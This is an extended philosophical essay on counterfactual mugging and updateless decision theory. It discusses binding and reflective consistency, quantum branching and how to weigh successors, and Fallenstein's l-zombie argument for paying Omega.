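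Suppose that she draws a low card and updates. Showing it reduces her loss to zero, whatever Bob would conclude from a hidden card, so she shows it. But her loss with a high card depends on what she would have done with a low one, just as the payoff on heads depends on what you would do on tails. If she hides the low card, she gives up 25 cents that she could have saved for certain, in order to reduce the loss she would have had if she had drawn a high card.

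Alice plays only once, and Bob sits in another room where he cannot see her face, so neither her reputation nor her expression explains the result. People follow similar policies in real life. A press officer who denies false rumours and declines to comment on true ones soon reveals which rumours are true, so some refuse to comment on any rumour, including false ones they would like to deny. Unlike Alice, though, press officers have reputations to protect.

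The case for hiding the low card depends on Bob responding to how Alice in particular thinks. If he judged her only by how most people play, her own policy would not affect his estimate, and she should show him the card. The case for paying Omega also depends on this kind of insight. But Bob's insight into Alice is much more ordinary than Omega's powers, so the game makes it harder to dismiss counterfactual mugging as a puzzle about magic.

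### Meacham's plans and Dai's algorithms

Christopher Meacham reached a similar view of choice through a debate about binding, the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a plan. His *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) begins with a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. She gains utility equal to the size of each piece she eats, but if she accepts infinitely many, she loses ten units and her place in Eden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, one more piece always makes her better off. So she takes them all and ends up with −9 units, although she could have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden by stopping after the first hundred pieces.

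Arntzenius and his co-authors blame Eve's expulsion solely on her inability to bind herself, not on decision theory. They say that rational agents who lack this ability can be exploited in some situations. Meacham generalizes their defence into the Binding Principle, which says that a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. An updater could use this principle to argue that missing out on Omega's $10,000 is no fault of theirs, because they would have signed a contract if anybody had offered them one in time.

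Meacham rejects the principle. He compares it with an older attempt to excuse decision theories by appeal to mixed acts, in which an agent lets chance choose among the options, and argues that both excuses fail for similar reasons. If he is right, it counts against a theory that its followers do badly whenever they cannot commit themselves in advance.

Meacham's own proposal, cohesive decision theory, removes the need for binding. You estimate your initial credences, find the plan with the highest expected utility by those credences, and perform the act it specifies. For Omega's problem, this is much the same as updateless choice. However, the theory does not mention algorithms, and its evidential and causal versions can disagree about whether to pay.

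Suppose Omega made its prediction before you were born. On the evidential version, the plan "pay if asked" is good evidence that Omega predicted payment, so it has the higher expected utility. On the causal version, your plan cannot affect the prediction, so paying loses an expected $50 and gains nothing, as it did for the follower of CDT who had to answer while Omega's hand still covered the coin. Meacham observes that, similarly, in Newcomb's problem a follower of CDT who can bind herself still takes both boxes if the prediction came before her birth.

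So choosing by the prior leads an agent to pay only if the agent also treats Omega's prediction as varying with its policy. Timeless decision theory treated the prediction this way but updated on the coin. A causal planner created after the prediction chooses by the prior but treats the prediction as fixed. Dai's proposal meets both requirements, since it scores outcomes by the prior and counts Omega's prediction among the logical consequences of the agent's output. Soares and Fallenstein also present policy selection and logical counterfactuals, a way of reasoning about what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output, as two separate advances on CDT and EDT.

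Policy selection doesn't make an agent generally willing to give money to predictors. In Soares and Fallenstein's case of the researcher who writes to an investor about a possible scandal, EDT recommends paying $100 million to avoid bad news. Policy selection recommends refusing, because it compares the expected losses of the two policies. An investor that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so it has a 99.6% chance of paying $100 million and a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million to a scandal, for an expected loss of $100.2 million. An investor that would refuse has an expected loss of only $0.6 million, from the scandal risk that both investors face. Policy selection does recommend paying Omega, which EDT recommends against.

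### Becoming a payer tomorrow

Supporters of updateless choice also argue that CDT and EDT themselves recommend becoming a payer if the chance comes early enough. Suppose someone offers to turn you into a payer today, before Omega has tossed any coin or predicted anything. If there is any chance that Omega will visit tomorrow, the change has a positive expected value on both theories, and you should accept. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls both theories dynamically inconsistent, because they favour agreeing to pay beforehand and refusing when Omega asks. A follower of either theory who could change how they make decisions would want to do so.

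A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would not choose to replace it. This standard is attractive because it does not depend on intuitions about Omega. It evaluates each theory by that theory's own criterion, which is causal consequences for CDT and conditional expectations for EDT.

The standard needs some restrictions to be fair. Meacham calls a rule self-recommending if it endorses behaving as its followers behave, and gives examples in which a rule fails this test without being at fault. If you know that a coin landed heads but expect to forget it, you may want your later self to bet on heads whatever the evidence then suggests. If you expect to start caring only about money, you may want to restrict what your later self can do. An alcoholic may see that the best plan is to go to the bar and drink nothing, but rightly stay at home because they would not stick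 to it. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update by conditionalisation, keep the same desires, and follow their rule.

Even then, neither theory always recommends following itself. Meacham's example for EDT is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. EDT recommends taking both boxes whatever you see in them. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so followers of EDT tend to get $1,000. People who take only the large box, even when they can see that it is empty, tend to find a million dollars in it. EDT, applied in advance, therefore recommends their rule over its own. His example for CDT is Eve, who would do better by following almost any rule that made her stop eating.

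Counterfactual mugging is another such case, and it meets Meacham's restrictions. An agent offered the change today expects to forget nothing, to want the same things tomorrow, and to apply their theory correctly. They still want to be different tomorrow because of how an accurate predictor will treat them.

This is a good argument for accepting the change, but it supports paying in fewer cases than it may seem to. A follower of CDT who accepts the change today has a reason to pay only if Omega makes its prediction afterwards, since the change cannot affect earlier predictions. A follower of EDT can also have a reason to pay when the prediction came first, because the change is evidence about what Omega predicted. Neither has any reason to become someone who pays for a toss they already know they have lost. If they could choose exactly what to become, they would become agents who pay only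 in cases that fall after a cut-off date.

Suppose a follower of CDT rewrites her way of deciding at noon. Her new policy is to pay Omega if its prediction depends on what she was like after noon, and to refuse if it relied on a scan of her brain from that morning. By the standards she had at noon, this is the best policy, and she would have no reason to change it again. Her new way of deciding is reflectively consistent in the sense that matters to the argument, so reflective consistency alone does not require everyone to pay.

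### Someone who never saw it coming

In Nesov's problem, you learn of the game only after you have lost, when it is too late for CDT or EDT to recommend committing to pay. To argue that you should pay, a supporter of updateless choice has to explain why you should act on a commitment you never made.

Demski and colleagues informally explain updateless decision theory as asking which act you would have committed to if you had foreseen your present position. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* explains why the question should concern a commitment you would have made rather than one you did make. No agent can think through every useful commitment as soon as it exists, but once it has had time to see a commitment's value, it can make that commitment retroactively by acting as if it had made it at the start. On this account, someone whom Omega catches unprepared failed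 to commit only because they had not yet thought about it.

This seems like a weak reason to pay. Suppose you would gladly have paid $100 last January to insure your house for the year, but you forgot, and the year passed without a fire. Nobody thinks you should pay the insurer now.

But the comparison leaves out that Omega rewards a willingness to pay and an insurer does not. If your house had burned down, the insurer would have paid you nothing, however willing you were to send cheques in years without fires. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on tails, even if they had never signed or considered anything beforehand. Paying for insurance after the event is therefore a bad policy by anyone's prior, while paying Omega without having committed beforehand has an expected value of $4,950.

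The supporter can also object to the cut-off date. The woman who changed at noon treats two equally accurate predictors differently because one scanned her a few hours earlier, even though before either scan she would have wanted to pay both. The cut-off is the moment she happened to get the chance to rewrite herself, which seems a strange thing for a rational choice to depend on. If she had thought of it a day sooner, she would now be paying the first Omega too.

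In a comment beneath Dai's post, one reader starts from the dislike of such exceptions and arrives at the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". Under this rule, an agent should return whatever its creator would have written for the input it has received, given enough time to write down the best output for every possible input. The agent therefore pays Omega, because a creator who did not yet know how the coin would land would have wanted it to pay. Another reader suggested the name "pass the buck" decision theory.

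For an agent that somebody designed, the rule answers the problem of the missing commitment. The designer existed before the toss and had a reason to build an agent that pays, so an unprepared agent that refuses is acting on its designer's oversight. It's less clear what the rule means for a person. Parents don't write lookup tables for their children, and even if they did, a grown child would want to know why they should still follow them. For people, an earlier or idealised version of themselves has to stand in for the creator, and that version never formed a view about Omega.

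*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts this consequence and treats the reason to pay as something like cooperation with your past self, which lies outside decision theory. The practical recommendations stay the same. This framing should appeal to someone who thinks the act of paying brings no benefit but that people should keep their word. It works best when an earlier self wanted the deal. An unprepared person made no promise, so the framing has to appeal to one they would have made, and hypothetical promises usually have much less force than real ones.

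*Embedded Agency* raises a further difficulty with deferring to the earlier self. This makes sense only if the earlier self could have foreseen every situation the agent might face, and real agents keep thinking of possibilities that had not occurred to them before. A person who had never imagined a being like Omega had no opinion about paying it, so we have to decide how much to add to the earlier self's knowledge before asking what it would have wanted.

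The updateless reply is therefore strong against agents with a cut-off date and weaker against people who refuse whenever they have already seen tails. It shows that refusing loses them money on average, even when they had no warning, but they never denied that. Their objection is that the average shouldn't guide someone who knows the coin landed tails, and the argument from self-modification gives them no new reason to change their minds once they know the result.

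### When updateless agents keep their own rule

If CDT and EDT fail the test of reflective consistency, it matters whether updateless agents can pass it. Demski and colleagues try to prove that they do under certain assumptions, though they call their results mathematical sketches. They say they know of no earlier published proof. In their terms, a property of an agent "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it later.

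Demski and colleagues' first theorem covers agents who score whole policies. Some policies include self-modification, which forces the agent to respond in a particular way to some later observation. For any such policy, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. For example, instead of rewiring itself so that it will pay Omega, a robot could pretend to rewire itself and then pay anyway. The theorem requires a fair world, in which two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. The self-modifying policy can then never score higher than the other, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

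The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of fairness, and some such assumption is unavoidable. In MacAskill's world where people burn followers of functional decision theory at the stake, an agent might well want to reason differently, even if it still acted the same way. The theorem doesn't apply to worlds like that, but it does apply to Omega, who responds to what agents would do regardless of how they decide.

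Demski and colleagues do not find this first result very satisfying, because an agent that settles its whole policy in one calculation never has to trust its later self to work anything out. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking when a situation arises. They want a proof in which the agent trusts its future decisions without knowing in advance what they will be, so they turn to the version of the theory that chooses one output at a time.

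That version can fail at coordination, as it did with the buttons, and an agent that expects to press red twice has a good reason to rewrite itself. The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each act in that policy also looks at least as good to the agent as its own act in the same situation. Given this and fairness, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. But the proof then assumes that the agent's decisions are already good, an assumption that Demski and colleagues themselves call bold and unjustifiable.

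A third theorem replaces this with assumptions about how the agent reasons about itself. The agent knows that its later choices will follow its decision rule, though it need not know what they will be. Each self-modification can change its response to only one other observation, and cannot force further modifications. Self-modifying to give a certain response has the same expected utility as already being disposed to give it. The agent also expects its separate choices to be compatible with one another. The agent again never strictly prefers to modify itself, given one more assumption about how well it can judge the value of its future choices.

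This last assumption is demanding because the agent's estimate of how well its future choice will turn out must be at least as high as the value of the best choice available, before the agent knows which choice that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The proof also requires the agent to hold probabilities about its own probabilities, which can lead to paradox without a careful theory of self-reference.

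For counterfactual mugging, the first theorem is enough to establish a difference between the two sides. Given fairness, an agent that already pays Omega because it scores policies has no reason to want a different rule, while an updater who thinks about future offers often does. However, the theorem assumes an agent that already chooses by its prior, so it provides no reason for a lifelong updater who has just lost the toss to start doing so. Stability also doesn't guarantee good judgement, since an agent with a foolish prior would score policies by that prior and keep its rule for the same reason.

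## What changes when the coin is quantum and both outcomes occur

An updater who has just lost the toss refuses to pay because the payment helps nobody. This reason is harder to defend if Omega used a quantum coin and the many-worlds view is true. The person in the reward branch, who receives $10,000 if you are someone who pays, is then as real as you are, and you are both equally successors of the person who existed before the toss. Nesov's postscript excluded quantum coins to keep this consideration out of his problem.

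When an ordinary coin lands tails, you learn that heads did not happen, which ends the ignorance that the probability of one half measured. When a quantum coin lands tails, you learn only which branch you are in, and the heads branch still exists. Each branch keeps its weight of one half whatever you learn, because the weight measures how the quantum state divides between the two outcomes. So someone who still chooses by branch weights after seeing tails is not ignoring anything they know.

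### Adding up the branches

Let w be the weight of the reward branch, as a share of the weight of the branch you were in before the toss. The asking branch has the remaining 1 − w. If you value what happens in every branch in proportion to its weight, being a payer is worth

10,000w − 100(1 − w)

dollars more to you than being a refuser. This is positive when w is greater than 100/10,100, or about 0.0099. At that threshold, you can picture 101 branches of equal weight. Omega hands over $10,000 in one of them and collects $100 in each of the others, which also comes to $10,000.

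The threshold for w is the same as for the probability of heads, because the algebra is the same. Seeing tails reduces the probability of heads to zero but leaves w unchanged, so with a fair quantum coin, being a payer is worth $4,950 both before and after you look.

This sum assumes all-branch concern, meaning you still care about the reward branch once you know you are not in it. With own-branch concern, you would care only about the future of the branch you are in. Before the toss, that future includes both outcomes, so you would sign a contract to pay. After you see tails, it includes only the asking branch, where paying leaves you $100 poorer.

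### Three theories and two kinds of concern

The table gives the value of paying minus the value of refusing, as each theory measures it, for someone who has seen tails. Omega has already made its prediction, and the quantum coin gives each outcome a weight of one half. The first column repeats the verdicts for a deterministic coin, which LessWrong's encyclopedia entry also gives. The other two columns are derived from the theories' definitions and are not published verdicts.

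| | Deterministic coin | Quantum coin, own-branch concern | Quantum coin, all-branch concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuse (−$100) | Refuse (−$100) | Refuse (−$50) |
| EDT | Refuse (−$100) | Refuse (−$100) | Pay ($4,950) |
| Updateless choice | Pay ($4,950) | Pay ($4,950) | Pay ($4,950) |

Caring only about one's own branch makes no difference to CDT or EDT. Under CDT, the only effect of paying is losing $100. Under EDT, paying is strong evidence that somebody in the reward branch has $10,000, but the agent doesn't care about that branch.

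Updateless choice recommends paying in this case if the agent scores policies by both the probabilities and the concerns it had before the toss, when both outcomes lay in its future. If it used its earlier probabilities but cared only about the branch where it is asked to pay, it would count only a loss of $100 at weight one half and refuse.

CDT still recommends refusing even if you care about every branch, because nothing you do in the asking branch causes anything in the reward branch. This is true whether Omega made its prediction before the toss or makes it in the reward branch from what it knew of you before the split. Paying only loses you $100 in a branch of weight one half, which counts as −$50.

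EDT now recommends paying. If you pay, you should expect that Omega predicted it and that your counterpart in the other branch has $10,000, for an average of $4,950 across the two branches. If you refuse, you should expect no reward there. You have updated fully and are certain that you are in the branch where Omega asks for money, but the reward branch is still real. If the coin were deterministic, paying would still be evidence of a favourable prediction, but that prediction would have earned nothing.

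An EDT follower with all-branch concern doesn't need to be confident in the many-worlds view to favor paying. Let m be their credence in that view, and suppose that seeing tails leaves m unchanged. Paying is then worth 4,950m − 100(1 − m), which is positive when m is above about 2%. So the lower right of the table depends much more on whether a person should care about the other branch than on whether they are sure it exists.

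### Weights as a guide to choice

The Born rule, which treats squared amplitudes as probabilities, predicts the results of experiments very well. But if every result occurs, it isn't obvious what the probabilities are probabilities of, or why anyone should weigh branches by squared amplitude. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch used decision theory to argue that a rational person who knew that all the outcomes would occur would bet as if each had a probability equal to its squared amplitude.

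Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, explains how Deutsch adapts the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. The possible states of the world become the branches a measurement will produce, and the consequences become what happens to the agent's copies in those branches. An act assigns a consequence to each branch. Before the toss, being a payer is an act that assigns $10,000 to one branch and −$100 to the other.

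In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009), the philosopher of physics David Wallace developed Deutsch's argument into a rigorous proof. The main idea starts with a measurement whose two results have equal weight. One bet pays a prize on the first result, and another pays the same prize on the second. Suppose that after either bet, your successors erase all record of the result and keep only the prize or the lack of one. They don't mind, since the record is worth nothing to them, so you shouldn't mind in advance. After the erasure, both bets leave the world in exactly the same physical state, so you should be indifferent between them.

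The argument needs one more step when the weights are unequal. If a branch with weight two thirds contains a prize, your successor there can split it into two branches of weight one third each without changing what anybody gets. There are then three branches of equal weight, two of which contain the prize, and the first argument applies again. Wallace extends this reasoning to all weights and to prizes of different values, and concludes that you should maximise expected utility with the weights as probabilities.

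If the proof works, it shows that someone who expects a quantum toss should put a value of $4,950 on a contract to pay Omega, but not that they should pay after losing. One of Wallace's axioms, state supervenience, makes an agent's preferences depend only on the physical state an act produces in the agent's own branch. The framework therefore assumes from the start that agents care only about their own branch. Once you are in the branch where Omega asks for payment, paying and refusing differ only by the $100 there.

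*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) finds problems with the proof's axioms and rejects its conclusion that deciding by the Born rule is rational. It also suggests that the proof may be circular, because Wallace defines the branches using a physical process that may presuppose the Born rule. *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016) is more favourable and identifies branching with chance. That would explain why the weights fit into the arithmetic so easily, but the reward branch would still be real, so whether the loser should care about it would remain an open question.

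### Caring about successors and caring about siblings

The philosopher Hilary Greaves's account of the weights makes this gap easier to see. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003), Greaves argues that someone facing a quantum measurement is not uncertain about anything, because they know they will have a successor in each branch. Greaves interprets the "probabilities" as degrees of care: a person cares about each future branch in proportion to its weight. Other authors call this a caring measure.

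Greaves does not claim to have proved that people must care in this way. Deutsch assumes that you should be indifferent between two ways of measuring the same thing if the bets on it are otherwise alike. Greaves thinks this is hard to justify without uncertainty, so she proposes accepting the link between weights and rational action as something close to a primitive. She sees no special difficulty in caring about several futures, because people's reasons for caring about a single future apply to each of several.

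Those reasons concern your future. Before the toss, the person in the reward branch was one of your future selves. Afterward they are more like a sibling, since you both descend from the same earlier person and neither of you will become the other. So the caring measure supports signing the contract but doesn't by itself support paying once you have lost. *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) describes its purpose as getting people to act before a measurement as if the outcomes were alternative possibilities with objective probabilities. Someone who continued to act this way after the toss would treat the reward branch as a possibility that didn't happen, and would keep the $100.

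Price offers some support for keeping all-branch concern after the toss. He imagines making a decision that will affect a group of children, whose total happiness he wants to maximise, and then learning that he will be reincarnated as one of them. If he keeps his concern for the whole group, the news does not change his choice. If he will come to care only about the child he becomes, Price thinks he does not survive in any sense that matters to the decision. By this standard, a loser with all-branch concern has kept the aims of the person who existed before the toss, while a loser with own-branch concern has become more selfish.

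This makes concern for all branches seem natural, but it doesn't make it compulsory. According to Price, decision theory lets people care about anything real, and rationality requires them to act on what matters to them now. If someone in the asking branch now cares only about that branch, Price's principle gives them no reason to pay. But on the same principle, paying isn't irrational just because the reward is in another branch. Many people would give up $100 if doing so were evidence that $10,000 was going to an identical twin they would never meet again.

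### Successors as a group

Once several real people are involved, a weighted sum is only one way of balancing their interests. Price objects to both the summing and the weighting. In his example, a shark bites off his leg at Bondi Beach, and a hospital offers to replace it with a copy of his other leg. He would accept a small risk of dying in the operation. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward without it. This troubles him much more than the risk did, and learning that the ward is in a branch of very low weight wouldn't make it trouble him less.

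Price suggests that someone who thinks of their successors as a group might refuse to let any of them fall below a certain level just to give others a modest benefit. They might also accept unequal good luck more readily than unequal bad luck. Price says such a person might play lotteries, accepting trivial losses for most successors so that one is certain to win the jackpot. Omega's usual offer has this form, so Price's doubts about weights don't count against paying $100 and might favour it even when the reward branch has very little weight, though they would count against paying if Omega asked for a leg.

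The physicist Adrian Kent also rejects the idea that rationality requires weighted averages. His *One world versus many* (2009) describes several ways of caring about successors, each of which he thinks is coherent. It is easy to derive whether someone who cares in each of these ways should adopt, before the toss, a policy of paying Omega.

| Strategy in Kent's paper | What it puts first | Weight of the reward branch at which it recommends paying |
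|---|---|---|
| Mean utilitarian | The weighted average | Above 1/101 |
| Median utilitarian | The successor in the middle of the distribution | Above 1/2 |
| Price-Rawlsian | The worst-off successor | None, if anyone has to pay |
| Future self elitist | The best-off successor | Any |

When the branches have exactly equal weight, the median utilitarian and the Price-Rawlsian refuse to sign up even before the toss, when there is no outcome to update on. The usual consensus that people should sign up in advance therefore depends on averaging over successors, as well as on the branches being real.

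Kent compares caring for successors with caring for descendants. Parents may divide an estate equally or according to need, and nobody thinks logic singles out one formula. He accepts that maximising the weighted average is defensible where it is well defined, but notes that a branch of tiny weight can dominate the average. For example, a branch with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ and a utility of −10³⁰ lowers the average by 100,000.

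Another alternative is to ignore weights and count branches. *Ethics in Many Worlds* explores what would follow if the world kept splitting into more copies and each copy mattered equally. In that case, a two-hour spa visit in ten days could be better than a five-hour visit today, because many more people would enjoy the later one. If we counted branches, the value of paying Omega would depend on how many times each branch had split since the toss. Wallace replies that there is no such number, because branches have no sharp boundaries and the count depends on how finely one divides them.

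If counting is impossible, weights are the obvious substitute, but it can seem odd that a person should matter less because their branch has a low weight. As *Ethics in Many Worlds* points out, their experiences feel just the same to them. One commenter answers that weight generalises counting, so multiplying by it is like multiplying a benefit by the number of people who receive it. This seems the best available defence of the weighted sum, although it requires accepting that there can be less of a person without that person feeling any different.

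### Whether earlier and later selves must agree

Wallace's proof relies on an axiom called diachronic consistency, which might seem to settle what the loser should do. Suppose an act available to you now will cause branching, and your successor in each branch will then prefer one further act to another. Under the axiom, you must now prefer the plan in which each successor does what they prefer. This rules out conflicts of interest between you and your successors.

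If your successors care only about their own branches, the one in the asking branch prefers to keep the $100, and the one in the reward branch has no choice to make. The axiom then implies that you should prefer a toss followed by refusal to a toss followed by payment, even though being a payer was worth $4,950 before the toss.

Whether this is a real conflict depends on what we hold fixed. In Wallace's formalism, an act is a physical change to the branch in which somebody performs it. If Omega has already made its prediction, the reward branch after the toss either contains the $10,000 or doesn't, and your successor in the asking branch can't change that. Paying only removes $100 from the asking branch, so your earlier and later selves both prefer refusing. The $4,950 comes from comparing two people with different ways of deciding, and the axiom doesn't cover that comparison.

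The other approach lets Omega's prediction vary with your policy, as updateless choice does. Then what one successor receives depends on what the other would do. The axiom leaves out that dependence because it concerns only each successor's preference about their own act. Updating fails to find the best policy in counterfactual mugging for the same reason. On this approach, the axiom's wording covers the case, but the axiom is a poor guide for anyone who wants the best policy for all their successors.

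Wallace defends the axiom by observing that, on the many-worlds view, people branch at least trillions of times a second. If they were generally in conflict with their successors, they could not carry out any plan. But he allows for isolated conflicts, such as when you ask a friend to stop you from ordering a third glass of wine, though he says people don't generally regard these as rational. A conflict over an offer like Omega's would be about as isolated as possible, so his argument from constant branching gives little reason to apply the axiom to it.

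Wallace also discusses making a copy of yourself, sending it to do a disagreeable task, and taking steps to stop it from shirking. He thinks this may be callous but isn't irrational. In a footnote, he adds that the plan is plausible only because the copy's actions can affect the original, which cannot happen between branches. Omega's offer falls between these cases because the successor who pays has no effect on the one who gets the reward, but the reward still depends on whether the first would pay.

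Kent doubts that the lack of interaction matters. Building on a suggestion of Elga's, he says he could now want a future containing both a king and a beggar descended from him, while knowing that the beggar would try to become a king. He sees nothing irrational in this, and thinks people's values change too much for anyone to have more than rough diachronic consistency. Wallace answers a milder version, in which someone wants to be a physicist in some branches and a musician in others, in *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), an earlier unpublished paper that he warns he may no longer endorse. He argues that a musician who would rather be a physicist will change careers again if they forget why they became a musician, but that if they remember, they can value the variety itself as part of the outcome.

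That answer suggests one way to remove the conflict over Omega. If you have all-branch concern and follow EDT, your earlier self and the loser both want the loser to pay. This agreement satisfies the axiom, but only because the loser still values the reward in the other branch. A follower of CDT also reaches agreement, by refusing from the moment Omega makes its prediction. Diachronic consistency is compatible with both positions, so it can't be used to choose between them.

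### Between the toss and the look

A quantum coin can land some time before anyone looks at it. During that interval, according to some supporters of the many-worlds view, you already have a counterpart in each branch, and you don't know which of them you are. They call this self-locating uncertainty, because you could know everything about the quantum state and still not know your own place in it. The physicist Lev Vaidman illustrated it with a case in which you take a sleeping pill around the time of the measurement and wake in a room that gives no clue to the result. *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* uses this case to interpret probability as ignorance of which branch you are in, even though all the results occur.

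Suppose Omega asks you during this interval for a binding answer about what you will do if the coin shows tails. Someone with own-branch concern gives each branch a credence of one half, so the verdicts are the same as for an ordinary coin under Omega's hand. EDT recommends agreeing to pay, and CDT recommends declining if Omega has already made its prediction. In the usual case, Omega makes the request after telling you that the coin landed tails. These verdicts then no longer apply, so self-locating uncertainty does not help someone with own-branch concern.

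Gao (2026) argues in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Exist in a Branching Universe?* that self-locating uncertainty cannot even explain why weights should act as probabilities. Gao says that an observer is in one branch rather than another only if their physical state includes a record of the result, but they can be uncertain only if they don't know the result. Gao concludes that we would have to divide the observer into a memory that holds the record and a part that makes decisions without access to it. The memory has no beliefs, so it can't be uncertain. The deciding part can be uncertain, but its state is the same in both branches, so there is no fact about which branch it is in. The two parts must exchange information to form a single agent, but doing so ends the uncertainty.

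Gao applies this to the sleeping pill and finds nobody in the story who both has a place in a branch and is unsure of it. An obvious reply is that the room places you in a branch even if nothing in your head does. Gao answers that you and the room together would then contain the record, and so would not be uncertain. But a person holding a covered coin is also part of a system that contains the answer, and that doesn't mean the person knows how the coin landed. So Gao's argument depends on the claim that being in a branch consists in having the record, which a defender of self-locating uncertainty can reject. Two people can be in different cities without differing internally, and it isn't clear why the same couldn't be true of branches.

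Even if Gao is right, the case for paying is only slightly weaker. Gao accepts that Deutsch and Wallace's decision-theoretic approach may still succeed, and Greaves's caring measure does not depend on uncertainty. Someone who cares about all branches can still add up the payoffs across them, even if they know exactly which branch they are in.

### Whether an ordinary toss branches

Omega's ordinary coin may already be a quantum coin if tossing it divides the world into branches of similar weight. Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* that all the probabilities we use successfully in practice come from quantum fluctuations, which physical processes amplify until they have visible effects.

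They estimate how quickly this happens by treating various systems as collections of colliding balls. Each collision magnifies small uncertainties about where the balls are. Quantum uncertainty affects which ball hits which after about eight collisions in billiards, and after about 25 for bumper cars. In air and water, the uncertainty is already large within a single collision.

A coin toss begins with a nerve signal whose timing varies by about a millisecond. Albrecht and Phillips trace the variation to the random motion of molecules in the fluid around the nerve cells, which they take to be quantum in origin. They assume that the hand moves upwards at 5 metres a second and the flick adds another 5, which makes the coin's time in the air uncertain by about 0.7 milliseconds. By their formula, a coin one centimetre across turns about 640 times a second, so the number of turns is uncertain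 by nearly half a turn, enough to make the result depend on the timing of the signal. If they are right and the many-worlds view is true, a coin flipped by hand lands heads in some branches and tails in others.

Albrecht and Phillips call this a plausibility argument and admit that they have probably left out significant factors. Their assumed spin rate also looks far too high for a normal toss. At 40 turns a second, the same timing uncertainty would change the number of turns by only about 0.03. Most tosses would then land the same way in nearly all the branches formed after the signal, although quantum noise could still determine the result of those that were close to landing the other way.

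At Omega's usual sums, someone who follows EDT and cares about all branches has reason to pay only if the branches with heads have more than 1/101 of the total weight. A deterministic coin that lands tails in 99.9% of branches by weight gives this person no reason to pay, but one that lands tails in 98% does. Nesov's "almost all" therefore has to mean more than about 99% if it is to stop a person from paying for the sake of the other branches.

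The weight also depends on the time from which we count. A toss that was practically settled when the coin left the thumb may have been open an hour earlier, when quantum noise could still affect how and when the person would flip it. Wallace suggests that chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow rapidly, are probably the main source of branching. If so, the same toss can be practically deterministic when we count from the flip but quantum when we count from an hour earlier. A person who cares about all the successors of their earlier self might then have a reason to pay, provided that enough of those branches contain Omega making the same offer. Someone who cares about all branches therefore has to choose a starting time, and the physics gives no reason to choose the moment of the toss.

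## Whether the gain must reach the payer, or anyone real

With a quantum coin, a loser who pays does so for a real person in another branch, who gets the $10,000. With Nesov's deterministic coin, practically nobody gets the $10,000, in this branch or any other. Anyone who pays on tails then does so because of a benefit that somebody would have received on heads, and the two sides disagree about whether such a benefit can be a reason to act.

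In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), DiGiovanni argues that a gain in the world where the coin landed the other way is no reason to pay, because that world doesn't exist. He thinks someone who can commit to paying before the toss should do so, but a person who first meets the problem after losing has no reason to choose as though the toss were still to come. He admits that he can't refute someone who takes it as a basic principle that choices should be best as judged by the prior. In a reply to Wei Dai under the post, he adds that he doesn't care about counterfactual worlds when the real one has its own problems.

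### Reasoning that nobody lives through

Benja Fallenstein, who wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* with Soares, used to hold a similar view. In 2010 Fallenstein thought the only reason to pay was that you would have wanted beforehand to become someone who pays. Suppose the toss took place a million years ago, and that on the reward outcome Omega would have made the sky green. Everybody who has ever lived has seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever stood to gain by becoming someone who pays in this case. Fallenstein concluded that you should refuse, but by 2014 thought you should pay.

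Part of the reason was an idea that Fallenstein calls the l-zombie, short for logical zombie. The usual philosophical zombie has a body and brain like ours and behaves as we do, but has no experiences. An l-zombie is a person who could have existed but doesn't. A program could compute everything this person would think and say, including "I think, therefore I am", but nobody ever runs it, so nobody has the experiences. Fallenstein thinks it is useful to ask how people should reason if there are l-zombies, but doesn't claim that there are any.

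You believe you exist because you have experiences, and an l-zombie's program would produce the same belief for the same reason. Fallenstein thinks you may keep the belief anyway. If everyone reasons this way, the l-zombies are wrong, but their thoughts never occur, so everyone who actually has the thought is right. The l-zombies' mistakes are also usually harmless, because real events seldom depend on what a nonexistent person would decide.

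In counterfactual mugging, a real person's gain can depend on what someone who never exists would say. Suppose the coin lands heads and Omega makes its prediction without a conscious simulation. Nobody hears a request for $100, so the person who would have heard one is an l-zombie. Omega still gives $10,000 to somebody real if it predicts that the l-zombie would say yes. An l-zombie who reasons "I can see that the coin landed tails, so there is nothing to gain" costs that real person the money. Real people can't use this reasoning without l-zombies using it too, because both go through the same steps from the same starting point. Fallenstein therefore thinks you should choose as if you were reasoning that is present on both outcomes and has no evidence about which one occurred.

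Like Fallenstein's argument, the simulation argument relied on the possibility that you are in the heads case, but it required someone there to have your experiences. Fallenstein's argument requires only a prediction that follows your reasoning. It still gives you no reason to pay an Omega that predicts people by their nationality.

Fallenstein prefers an example with higher stakes, in which selfishness plays no part. Omega's coin had a one in 1,000 chance of landing on the asking side, and it did. Omega now lets you choose whether to save humanity or destroy it. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have saved humanity if it predicted you would choose destruction, and destroyed humanity if it predicted you would choose to save it. The policy of choosing destruction saves humanity with a probability of 999 in 1,000, compared with one in 1,000 for the policy of choosing to save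 it. An updater with no selfish motives chooses to save humanity, because that saves everyone who exists. Fallenstein chooses destruction, and adds that you should be deeply sad about it, since any real person who makes this choice is about to see humanity destroyed.

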